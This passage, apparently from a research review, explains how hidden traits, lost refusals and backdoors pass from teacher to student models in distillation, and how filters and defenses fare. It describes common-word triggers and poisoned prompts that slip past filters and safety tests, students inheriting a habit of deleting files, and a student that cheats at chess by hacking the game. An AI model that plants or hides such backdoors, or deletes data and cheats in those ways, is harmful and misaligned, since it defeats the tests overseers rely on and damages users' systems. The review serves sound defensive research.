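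The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will gain a particular trait from the teacher. If the score for 7 depended only on b, the teacher's change in a wouldn't affect the score, so J · Δ would be zero and the student would learn nothing about owls. The student could also move closer to the teacher overall while losing some of its preference for owls. If the teacher's b had fallen to −0.6 while its a rose to 0.4, its score for 7 would be −0.2, and the student's first step would lower both parameters by 0.02.

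The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because an instruction in the prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights. And it describes a single training step, while real training takes thousands. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, point out that each later step starts from different weights, where changing a given parameter may affect the same output differently. In their experiments with small networks, transfer grew as the teacher's weights moved away from the starting point, then weakened as they moved further.

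*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the effect lasts over many training steps. It repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues using a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started with the teacher's original random weights and learned to match only the three spare outputs, on images of random noise. Although the student was never trained on images of digits, it recognized 55% of them on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

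Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of each step in the student's training with the direction that would improve its digit recognition. The two were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the similarity was positive in 78% of steps. This very small but persistent overlap was enough to pass on the skill. When the researchers removed it from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

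Zhang and Chen also show that the information a student gets from its teacher matters. They started with networks that recognized both digits and clothing, and retrained the teachers to confuse trousers with sandals. Students then learned only from the teachers' scores for digits. The student confused trousers with sandals about 41% as often as its teacher when the network was very small, but almost never with two convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

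### Why it mostly fails between model families

The two-parameter example also shows why the models need a shared starting point. In a different model, the score for 7 might be b − a. Training that model to match the teacher's score of 0.4 would lower its a, making it less likely to prefer owls. Training on the numbers passes on the trait only if the student's parameters affect both in the same way as the teacher's.

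The results mostly fit this explanation. Numbers from a version of GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of another GPT-4.1 nano, but not those of a Qwen2.5 student. Transfer also failed between most pairs of GPT models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think started from the same checkpoint.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity. A student trained on numbers the teacher writes under that instruction learns a similar direction. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. Undoing the change along the corresponding direction in a trained student removed over half of the effect.

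This account also predicts which traits will transfer. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added the matching direction to an untrained model and measured how often it named that animal. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the direction had no effect, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either.

Different models represent cats with different directions, and these directions have different side effects on the numbers each model generates. Adding the right direction to Qwen made it better at predicting numbers from the biased Qwen teacher, but adding the equivalent direction to OLMo, a model from another family, made OLMo worse at predicting them.

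Hidden traits can sometimes pass between model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer through numbers between different base models. But when developers distill a large language model into a smaller one for speed, the two can't have identical weights, which should limit this kind of transfer. The risk is greater when teacher and student are the same size and come from the same checkpoint, as when a lab merges several specialist models into one. Few-step image models also usually start as copies of their teachers, but none of these experiments tested one.

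### Is it only an artifact of LoRA?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argues that the effect depends on training with LoRA. A setting called the rank determines how many numbers LoRA can adjust. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, while preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. Each preference transferred more weakly at lower and higher ranks, and none transferred when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they did the same in three model families.

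This seriously challenges the evidence from open-weight models, which Cloud and colleagues trained with rank-8 LoRA. It is less relevant to their GPT results, because they fine-tuned those models through OpenAI's service, which doesn't disclose its training method. Nief and colleagues leave those stronger results unexplained. The digit-recognition students also picked up their teachers' skill without LoRA, so in at least some networks the effect doesn't depend on LoRA.

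Feng and colleagues answered the argument more directly in November by tuning the learning rate separately for each rank. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. With separate tuning, the lowest ranks showed the strongest transfer, and transfer declined steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

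However, full fine-tuning also produced strong transfer when students trained on 500,000 different lists. Repeating a small set didn't have the same effect. High-rank students trained 40 times on 10,000 lists still showed less transfer than students trained twice on 25,800 lists. Blank and colleagues had found that transfer needed an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, but plain gradient descent also worked once the student had enough different examples.

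Feng and colleagues suggest that transfer is strongest when training favors simple changes to the model. A student with many free parameters and little data can memorize each list separately. With fewer free parameters or much more data, a single change that accounts for all the lists is easier to learn, and a preference for cats may be such a change. Consistent with this, they found that penalizing large weight changes also strengthened transfer in high-rank students. This is surprising because developers often use such penalties to prevent unwanted side effects.

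LoRA therefore isn't necessary for subliminal learning, but it makes the effect much easier to produce. Feng and colleagues reported results for each setup at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer while keeping the student's text coherent, so ordinary training might produce a weaker effect.

Nief and colleagues also found, in a result that still stands, that the trait often appears only when the student gets the same system prompt (the standing instruction that opens a conversation) as in training. A rank-32 student trained with Qwen's default prompt named wolves 50% of the time when tested with that prompt and 13% of the time with no system prompt. Another student, trained with a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT, named wolves 98% of the time under that prompt but only 1% of the time under a prompt identifying it as Qwen. A safety test that uses a single system prompt could therefore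 miss an inherited trait.

### How complex can the trait be?

A favorite animal is a simple trait that a developer could produce with one sentence in a prompt. Four researchers, three of them from the original study, have since tried harder cases. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) reports that skills can also pass through unrelated text.

Researchers trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 general questions. They removed anything related to counting or spelling and trained a student on the rest. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%, compared with 95% for the teacher. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the student reached 44%, a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 27%. With the best instruction they tried in a prompt, accuracy reached only 30%.

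The skill didn't transfer to a student from another model family. A Nemotron student trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, while its control scored 9.3%. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 81%, so it was able to learn the task.

A harder test used a skill the student couldn't have had before. The researchers created a small random network that turns four numbers into four others, and trained a teacher to predict its output from 50,000 examples. The student trained only on the teacher's word lists and general answers, with every digit removed. Its predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the network's output, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula.

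This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on the teacher's text learned the answer format but nothing useful about the numbers. Forms of distillation that give the student more information than text alone may therefore also pass on more hidden traits.

The most relevant result for safety involves cheating at chess. The researchers steered a teacher to cheat in a game that a model can win only by hacking it, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for number lists then tried to cheat in 58% of their games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for control students.

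These findings suggest that a single steering vector can't explain every case. Dubiński and colleagues trained such vectors directly on both skills. For the random network, the best vector did as well as the student on ordinary inputs but much worse on inputs between the whole numbers used in training. The student had evidently learned something more general.

### How much of a weakened teacher's compliance gets through?

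The traits so far were ones that researchers added. Distillation might also pass on the absence of a safeguard. In the experiment described earlier, König and colleagues weakened the refusals of their Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 teachers to several degrees. They then measured how much of the damage reached students that began as copies of the original models and trained on the teachers' harmless answers:

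transfer ratio = (student − control student) / (weakened teacher − original teacher)

Each term is an attack success rate, which the table gives in percent. A ratio of 0 means none of the teacher's extra compliance reached the student, and 1 means all of it did. For the most weakened Qwen teacher, the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61.

| Weakening of the teacher | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Ratio | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio |
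|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 2 | – | 4 | 6 | – |
| Mild | 14 | 1 | −0.08 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 0.07 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 0.25 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 0.32 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 |

The Llama students stayed safe until their teacher had lost nearly all of its refusals. Even when the teacher carried out 45% of harmful requests, its student carried out only 5%. The Qwen students became steadily less safe as soon as their teacher began to lose its refusals. König and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's original safety training was more robust, but they tested only one model from each family, so they can't rule out other differences between the models.

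The largest Llama figure is less reliable than the rest because 19% of that teacher's replies to the harmful test requests were garbled. Each rate comes from only 100 requests. Still, the Qwen student's rise from 6% to 60% is far too large to be chance, and the control student rules out fine-tuning itself as the cause.

Ordinary imitation, rather than subliminal learning, may explain part of this effect. A teacher with suppressed refusals might answer harmless questions more directly or with fewer warnings, and a student could copy that. The study also didn't include teachers steered in a random direction, which would have shown whether any disturbance of the teacher has a similar effect.

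### Unsafe habits in AI agents

AI agents act by calling software tools, so a bad habit can do direct damage. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama 8B teacher to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "clean", and trained a student on the rest.

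The students faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where deletion was possible but not required. One control student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. Another learned from a teacher trained on the deletion tasks with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. The first column shows results when the models only stated a plan. The other two show results when the models could investigate first and their actions took effect in a simulated system. All figures are percentages.

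| Model | Chose destruction first, plan only | Chose destruction first, acting | Destroyed something, acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Control, random tasks | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Control, reversible actions | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

The first column overstates the hidden transfer. Even the student of the harmless random-task teacher chose a destructive action in 16% of cases, apparently because training on short plans made it commit to an action at once. When the models could investigate first, both control students returned to near the original rate for first actions, but the deleting teacher's student did not. The 20-point gap between that student and the reversible-action control is the best evidence that the deleting habit itself transferred.

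Three students trained in separate runs of the same recipe chose a destructive action first in 60%, 9% and 38% of the plan-only tests. One distilled agent passing a safety test is therefore weak evidence that another trained with the same recipe is safe. The students also mostly obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion, so a test that includes this rule could miss their tendency to delete.

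The barrier between model families was less clear here. When three Qwen students learned from the Llama teacher, their average rate rose from 16% to 25%, but one student's rate fell to 4%. The experiment had no matching Qwen control, so the rise could come from training on short plans alone.

Dang and colleagues couldn't find what carried the habit. The filtered plans still differed visibly from the original model's plans. They averaged 9 to 14 words, compared with about 65, and a simple word-counting classifier could tell the two sets apart perfectly. But control teachers wrote in the same style without passing on the habit, so style alone can't explain the transfer.

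The filter may have helped create the signal. It removed 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers' plans. The student could therefore have learned something about the teacher from which tasks were missing, even if every remaining plan was harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because transfer also occurred in larger models where the filter kept most of the plans.

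### When the data are ordinary answers

Ordinary answers can pass traits between model families, which number lists usually can't do. Feng and colleagues describe a related effect called phantom transfer. A teacher with a hidden preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answers general questions, and rules and an AI judge remove answers that hint at the preference. Students from other families can still acquire it. Later work found that people and AI judges could often identify the preference by reading the filtered data closely. The meaning of the answers still contained faint clues, which a student from any family could learn from.

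A July 2026 experiment on how models identify themselves shows a similar effect without any hidden preference. Researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and removed any that mentioned AI or named a model or company. They used LoRA to train open-weight models on each model's remaining answers, with human answers to the same questions as a control.

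After training on human answers, the raw pretrained model OLMo-3-32B called itself a GPT model in 46% of replies and Claude in 3%. It called itself a GPT model in 71% of replies when trained on GPT-4o's answers instead, and Claude in 53% when trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers. When asked casually who it worked for, the Claude-trained version usually named Anthropic.

These students didn't share their teachers' starting weights, so the theorem can't explain the result. The likely cause is the students' pretraining data. Recent pretraining data contains many chatbot conversations, from which a model can learn both how Claude writes and that the writer of such text calls itself Claude. Models with older pretraining data showed less of the effect. When the researchers had another model rewrite Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English, the effect almost disappeared in two of three students.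 The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept a little under half of it, so the content of the answers may also have played a role.

The new identity seems shallow. A large Qwen model that called itself Claude in 40% of replies still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China every time, while the real Claude called Taiwan's status complex and contested. The largest changes are hard to dismiss, even though the experiment was small, with one training run per setup and 22 questions about identity.

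In the dispute over copied models, a model's claim to be another model is weak evidence of large-scale copying, because it can learn to make that claim from web text or from a small amount of training on another model's style. Kimi K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude in English, but this doesn't prove that Moonshot distilled Claude, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes identifies itself as DeepSeek in Chinese.

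### What filtering can and can't do

Filtering removes what a person or classifier can recognize. It stops a student from learning openly harmful answers, and a careful reader may catch the faint clues in phantom transfer. Filtering works much less well when no single example looks wrong. Dang and colleagues added an AI auditor that flagged all five destructive plans they tested it on. The auditor removed only one plan in 1,200 from their filtered data, and students trained on the remaining plans were no safer.

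A more promising approach targets the tokens that carry the signal. Earlier research found that teachers with different favorite animals write almost identical number lists when they always choose the most likely token. The lists differ only at scattered tokens, called divergence tokens. Most of the effect disappears if the student doesn't train on them.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) helps explain why so few tokens matter. It measured how much more likely each token in a teacher's text became when the model had the trait. On average, five tokens in each sequence accounted for 67% of the total difference for a preference for owls, and 71% for a tendency to give malicious replies.

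Finding divergence tokens requires comparing the teacher with others that have different traits, and a developer who doesn't know what to look for won't have those other teachers. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that doesn't need them, which estimates how much each token in the training data pushed a model towards naming a certain animal. In Qwen2.5-3B, the highest-ranked 10% of tokens produced the same preference for dogs as the whole dataset. The method worked less well for elephants, and the researchers could not explain why its success varied between models.

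Ignoring single tokens usually worked better than discarding whole examples, probably because the important tokens are spread across many lists. But even this method works only if the developer knows which trait to look for. Weckbecker and colleagues had to supply answers that named the animal, and a developer can't do the same for an unknown trait.

Changing the data can block a hidden trait even when no one knows what the trait is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal. But shuffling would also ruin code or a chain of reasoning, so it isn't an option for most useful training data. Having an unrelated model rewrite the answers is more practical, as the caveman experiment suggests, but the student would then learn partly from the rewriter.

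No filter can guarantee that a dataset is safe for every use. The same 25,800 number lists had almost no effect on one student and a very strong effect on another, depending on how much of the model the researchers trained. A developer can lower the risk by choosing a teacher and student from different families, or by checking the teacher for unwanted traits before collecting its answers. The developer still needs to test the finished student with several system prompts and with tasks where it is free to choose a harmful action.

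## Do backdoors pass from teacher to student?

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd word. Backdoors usually don't reach the student if the trigger never appears in the distillation data. But they can if the trigger consists of common words, and they often do once a small share of the training prompts contains the trigger. A backdoor is harder to find than the traits in subliminal learning, because a backdoored model can pass every test that leaves out the trigger.

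### Why a rare trigger usually gets lost

In the earlier burglary example, the teacher gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.90. Suppose someone has tampered with this teacher so that the probability drops to 0.05 when the request contains a made-up word. The student learns only from the teacher's probabilities on the student's training prompts. If none of those prompts contains the made-up word, training pushes the student towards 0.90, just as it would if no one had tampered with the teacher.

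In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six backdoors from earlier research, each of which made a Llama 2 model answer harmful requests when its trigger appeared. They distilled each backdoored teacher into a clean Llama 2 chat model, using the teacher's probabilities on Alpaca's everyday instructions, where the trigger words were rare or absent. With the trigger present, the students' attack success rates were between 0.7% and 5.7%, close to their rates without it.

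Five of the six teachers had weak backdoors, with success rates of 10% to 37%, so there was little to pass on. The sixth provides stronger evidence against transfer, because its backdoor had a success rate of 93.3% and its student's rate was only 2.0%.

### Triggers made of common words

De Muri and colleagues then tried triggers made of several words that are each common in the distillation data but rarely appear together. The full trigger almost never appears, so the teacher's answers look normal. But each word alone slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities towards the hidden behavior, and the student can learn those shifts.

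Suppose a backdoor makes a teacher answer in French. For an ordinary prompt, the odds that the first word of the answer is French are 1 to 100, and each of three trigger words multiplies those odds by five. One trigger word raises them to only 5 to 100, so the teacher still nearly always answers in English. All three raise them to 125 to 100, better than even. A student that has learned the effect of each trigger word separately may therefore switch to French the first time it sees all three.

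The table shows how often, in percent, students distilled on Alpaca showed the hidden behavior without and with the trigger. When the trigger was present, the teachers gave harmful replies at least 96% of the time and replied in French at least 82% of the time.

| Teacher → student | Harmful, without | Harmful, with | French, without | French, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.2 3B | 1.9 | 23.9 | 1.9 | 62.8 |
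| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | 45.3 | 63.3 | 1.7 | 49.7 |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B | 5.1 | 25.3 | 1.9 | 62.8 |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 21.1 | 20.7 | 3.3 | 68.6 |

The French backdoor clearly reached all four students. It passed from Llama to Mistral, so unlike most subliminal learning, it didn't require the teacher and student to start from the same model. The results for harmful replies are less consistent. The Mistral student gave them equally often with and without the trigger, so it had become less safe in general but had no working backdoor for harmful replies. The Qwen student had also lost much of its ordinary safety.

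To check the explanation, De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca example containing any of the trigger words, then gradually put them back. The backdoor got stronger as they did so, and most of the effect came from examples with exactly one of the words.

An attacker therefore has to guess roughly what data the developer will use. When the researchers chose the trigger for Alpaca but distilled on other data, the French backdoor still worked 50% of the time with programming tasks and 11% with math problems. The success rate of the backdoor for harmful replies fell to 9% with programming tasks, about the same as for a student of an untampered teacher.

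### Number lists, ordinary answers and probabilities

De Muri and colleagues' students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the teacher's text alone could pass on hidden properties. It compared a backdoor that makes a model refuse ordinary requests with knowledge gained by training on a benchmark. A student that picks up this knowledge can score misleadingly high on the benchmark without ever seeing its questions.

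The teachers were small Qwen and Gemma models, and each taught one student of its own size and one smaller student. The students trained on either number lists or answers to Dolly questions, using either the teacher's text or its probabilities. The table shows average percentages across the four students. GPQA and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice science tests. The last column shows how often the students refused prompts containing a common-word trigger.

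| Student trained on | GPQA | ARC-Challenge | Refused with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting checkpoint) | 26.3 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| Number lists, text | 29.4 | 75.1 | 1.1 |
| Number lists, probabilities | 28.2 | 74.7 | 5.0 |
| Dolly answers, text | 31.1 | 75.9 | 1.1 |
| Dolly answers, probabilities | 31.1 | 75.2 | 57.5 |

Mansurov and colleagues conclude that benchmark knowledge passes through all four kinds of training, while the backdoor passes only through training that uses the teacher's probabilities. The evidence that number lists carry benchmark knowledge is mixed. The GPQA test has 198 questions, so a 3-point gain is about six questions. The researchers trained another student on number lists from a teacher that hadn't studied GPQA, and it scored only three questions lower than the student whose teacher had.

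ARC-Challenge gives stronger evidence. The same small Qwen student scored 56.3% after training on number lists from the benchmark-trained teacher and 47.4% after training on lists from the ordinary teacher. This is surprising because the student was smaller than its teacher, and traits rarely pass through number lists between models with different starting weights. The Gemma students barely changed, but their teacher hadn't gained anything from ARC training. Most results come from single runs, so this one needs to be repeated.

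When trained on the teacher's probabilities for its answers to Dolly questions, the largest Gemma student refused 85.5% of prompts containing the backdoor trigger, compared with 1.5% when trained on the text alone. The teacher answered these questions normally, so its text contained almost no sign of the backdoor, but its probabilities showed the answers it had nearly given. Dubiński and colleagues also found that a teacher's probabilities pass on hidden skills that its text does not.

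A rare made-up trigger also partly survived in this setup. The largest Gemma student refused 41.5% of prompts containing it, whereas De Muri and colleagues' students had lost such triggers almost completely. Mansurov and colleagues don't explain the difference. Subliminal learning may have contributed, since the student began from the same checkpoint as its teacher, but the same was true of De Muri and colleagues' Llama 2 students. A backdoor is therefore less likely to transfer when its trigger is absent from the data, but it still can.

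### Does the student learn from the teacher or the data?

A developer may collect prompts from public sources, where an attacker can plant the trigger. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, November 2026) studied students with the trigger, a rare two-letter string, in 150 of their 3,000 prompts (5%). Their teachers gave a fixed refusal when the string appeared in an ordinary request.

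They wanted to know whether the student had learned the teacher's exact trigger or just refused whenever a prompt looked odd. They therefore also tested six other two-letter strings and defined

selectivity = refusal rate with the trigger − average refusal rate with the other strings

One group of Qwen teachers refused 96% of prompts with the trigger and 51% with other strings, for a selectivity of 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, for a selectivity of −0.03. These students had not learned the backdoor, although they still refused more often than they should.

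The researchers put the trigger either at a random place in the prompt or always at the end. For comparison, they trained reference students without a teacher, using the same prompts paired with human answers, or with the fixed refusal if the prompt contained the trigger. The table shows average selectivity.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
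|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3B → 0.5B), random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, end | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B → 1B), random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2, end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 (4B → 1B), random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3, end | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one. They learned it from the 150 planted examples, so using a trustworthy teacher would not have helped if an attacker controlled the answers as well as the prompts. Qwen's student, the smallest, needed the teacher to learn the backdoor. With the trigger at random positions, the teacher also mattered for Llama and Gemma, perhaps because each example put the trigger in a different context.

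A backdoor can lose selectivity by becoming broader rather than weaker. Gemma students trained with random positions still refused 79% of prompts with the trigger, but they also refused 26% of prompts with other strings, compared with 14% for the teacher.

When the Qwen student trained only on the teacher's text, its selectivity was 0.40, about three-quarters of the effect of full distillation. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, training on text transferred almost none of the backdoor, but the prompts didn't contain the full trigger. The Qwen student's training text included 150 examples in which the backdoor was triggered. With only 60 such examples, the student's selectivity was 0.01 even with full distillation.

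### A compromised safety teacher

In on-policy distillation, one of the better ways to teach a student to refuse, the teacher judges every token the student writes. The method could still seem safer because the student never trains on text from the teacher. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (October 2026), Luo, Qi and colleagues used Qwen2.5 teachers that reliably refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They trained students that started without a backdoor on 1,000 prompts, plus a small number containing the trigger.

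The table shows average attack success rates on five tests, in percent. The column headings give the number of triggered prompts as a percentage of the 1,000 other prompts, so the students in the third column (3%) were trained with 30 triggered prompts.

| Teacher → student | Before, no trigger | After, no trigger | Trigger, 1% | Trigger, 3% | Trigger, 5% | Trigger, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
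| 3B → 3B | 33.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 66.1 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| 7B → 7B | 16.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 49.7 | 82.7 | 74.0 |
| 3B → 1.5B | 26.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20.1 | 98.4 |
| 7B → 3B | 33.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 52.3 |

Luo and colleagues summarize the success rate at 3% as "up to 70%", but their detailed results give 66.1%. The 3% result took only 30 triggered prompts. Without the trigger, every student was much safer than before training, so the training would have looked successful on an ordinary safety test.

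Even ten triggered prompts can be harmful if the student trains for longer. The low rates at 1% came from students that made eight passes through the data. When the 3B student made 16 passes, its rate with ten triggered prompts rose to 67%.

The delay probably occurs because the researchers, to save computation, compared the two models only on the student's 16 most likely tokens. If "Sure" isn't among them, the high probability the teacher assigns to it has no direct effect. But the backdoored teacher also assigns "Sorry" a low probability, so training makes "Sorry" less likely in the student and every other token slightly more likely. Eventually "Sure" enters the top 16, and training can then raise its probability directly. Consistent with this explanation, the student's agreement with the teacher rose slowly over the first eight passes and faster afterward, along with the success rate.

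Luo and colleagues propose a mitigation called Lazy Defense, which limits how strongly the teacher can correct any one token the student writes:

feedback = log q(a) − log p(a), kept between −τ and τ

Suppose the student gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.90 and the backdoored teacher gives it 0.001. The feedback would normally be −6.8, but a limit of τ = 1 reduces it to −1. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, because the limit applies to every prompt.

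Lazy Defense delays the backdoor but doesn't reliably stop it. For the 1.5B student with 5% triggered prompts, the backdoor's success rate after 12 passes was 1%, compared with 91% for the usual method. It rose to 20% after 16 passes. For the 3B student, it was already 70% after 12 passes, about the same as without the defense. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't see when the backdoor appears, and so has no obvious point at which to stop training.

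On-policy distillation may pass on backdoors more easily than other methods. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods using a 3-billion-parameter Llama as both teacher and student, with the trigger in 2% of about 10,000 prompts. The backdoor's success rate was 89% with on-policy training and between 53% and 62% with the three off-policy methods. One off-policy method used the same reverse KL formula as on-policy training but applied it to the teacher's text, so the difference seems to come from training on the student's own text.

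When only 0.5% of prompts contained the trigger, on-policy students still reached backdoor rates of 32% to 72% in four teacher–student pairs. Luo and colleagues found low rates at 1%, but their 1% was only ten prompts, while the 0.5% here was about 50 of 10,000. The number of triggered prompts may matter more than their share.

Fu, Zheng and colleagues also tested a defense that replaces unusual words in each prompt with synonyms and checks whether the teacher's probabilities change. If they change noticeably, the student learns from the probabilities for the reworded prompt. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 89% to 15%. A looser setting left the rate at 40% but gave better scores for following instructions (78% compared with 71%) and general knowledge (64% compared with 60%). The defense assumes that the trigger is an unusual word, so it would probably miss triggers made of common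 ones.

### What a clean result can show

A teacher that looks safe may still have a backdoor. Without the trigger, De Muri and colleagues' backdoored Llama 3 teacher answered 3.1% of harmful requests, while the original model answered 10%, so a developer choosing between them on ordinary safety scores would pick the backdoored one. It scored better because the training that added the backdoor also included examples of refusal.

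Even searching the teacher for backdoors may not be enough. In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built backdoors that stay dormant in the teacher and activate only in the student, even when the distillation data is clean. Existing detection methods didn't reliably find them. That work was on computer vision, and none of the language-model studies here tested such a backdoor.

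A clean dataset gives better protection, at least against simple triggers. When Sumit and colleagues removed every triggered prompt, the students' selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in all three families. But a developer can't remove common words from a dataset, and Mansurov and colleagues' rare trigger partly survived even though it never appeared in the data. The dataset needs checking even when the teacher is trustworthy. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) used a clean teacher and gave image classifiers a backdoor by altering only the distillation images.

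A test that finds no backdoor in a student rules one out only for the inputs it includes. Even a test that uses the right trigger can miss the backdoor. Gemma teachers that learned a trigger at the end of prompts also responded to it in the middle 44% to 89% of the time. Their students responded at least 85% of the time when the trigger was at the end, but only 10% to 14% of the time when it was in the middle, so a test that put it in the middle would have made them look nearly clean. The scoring method can also hide a backdoor. Mansurov and colleagues' students refused in their own words, so a search for the teacher's exact sentence found no backdoor in any of them, including one that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts.

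Sumit and colleagues recommend testing the teacher and student on the same inputs, with the trigger in several positions, and training a reference student without the teacher. These steps help investigate a suspected trigger but can't find an unknown one. A developer who has to use an untrusted teacher can lower the risk by training the student on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities, with prompts from a source the attacker can't influence. Across the four triggers Mansurov and colleagues tried, students trained on text refused 1.7% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 20.5% for students trained on probabilities.
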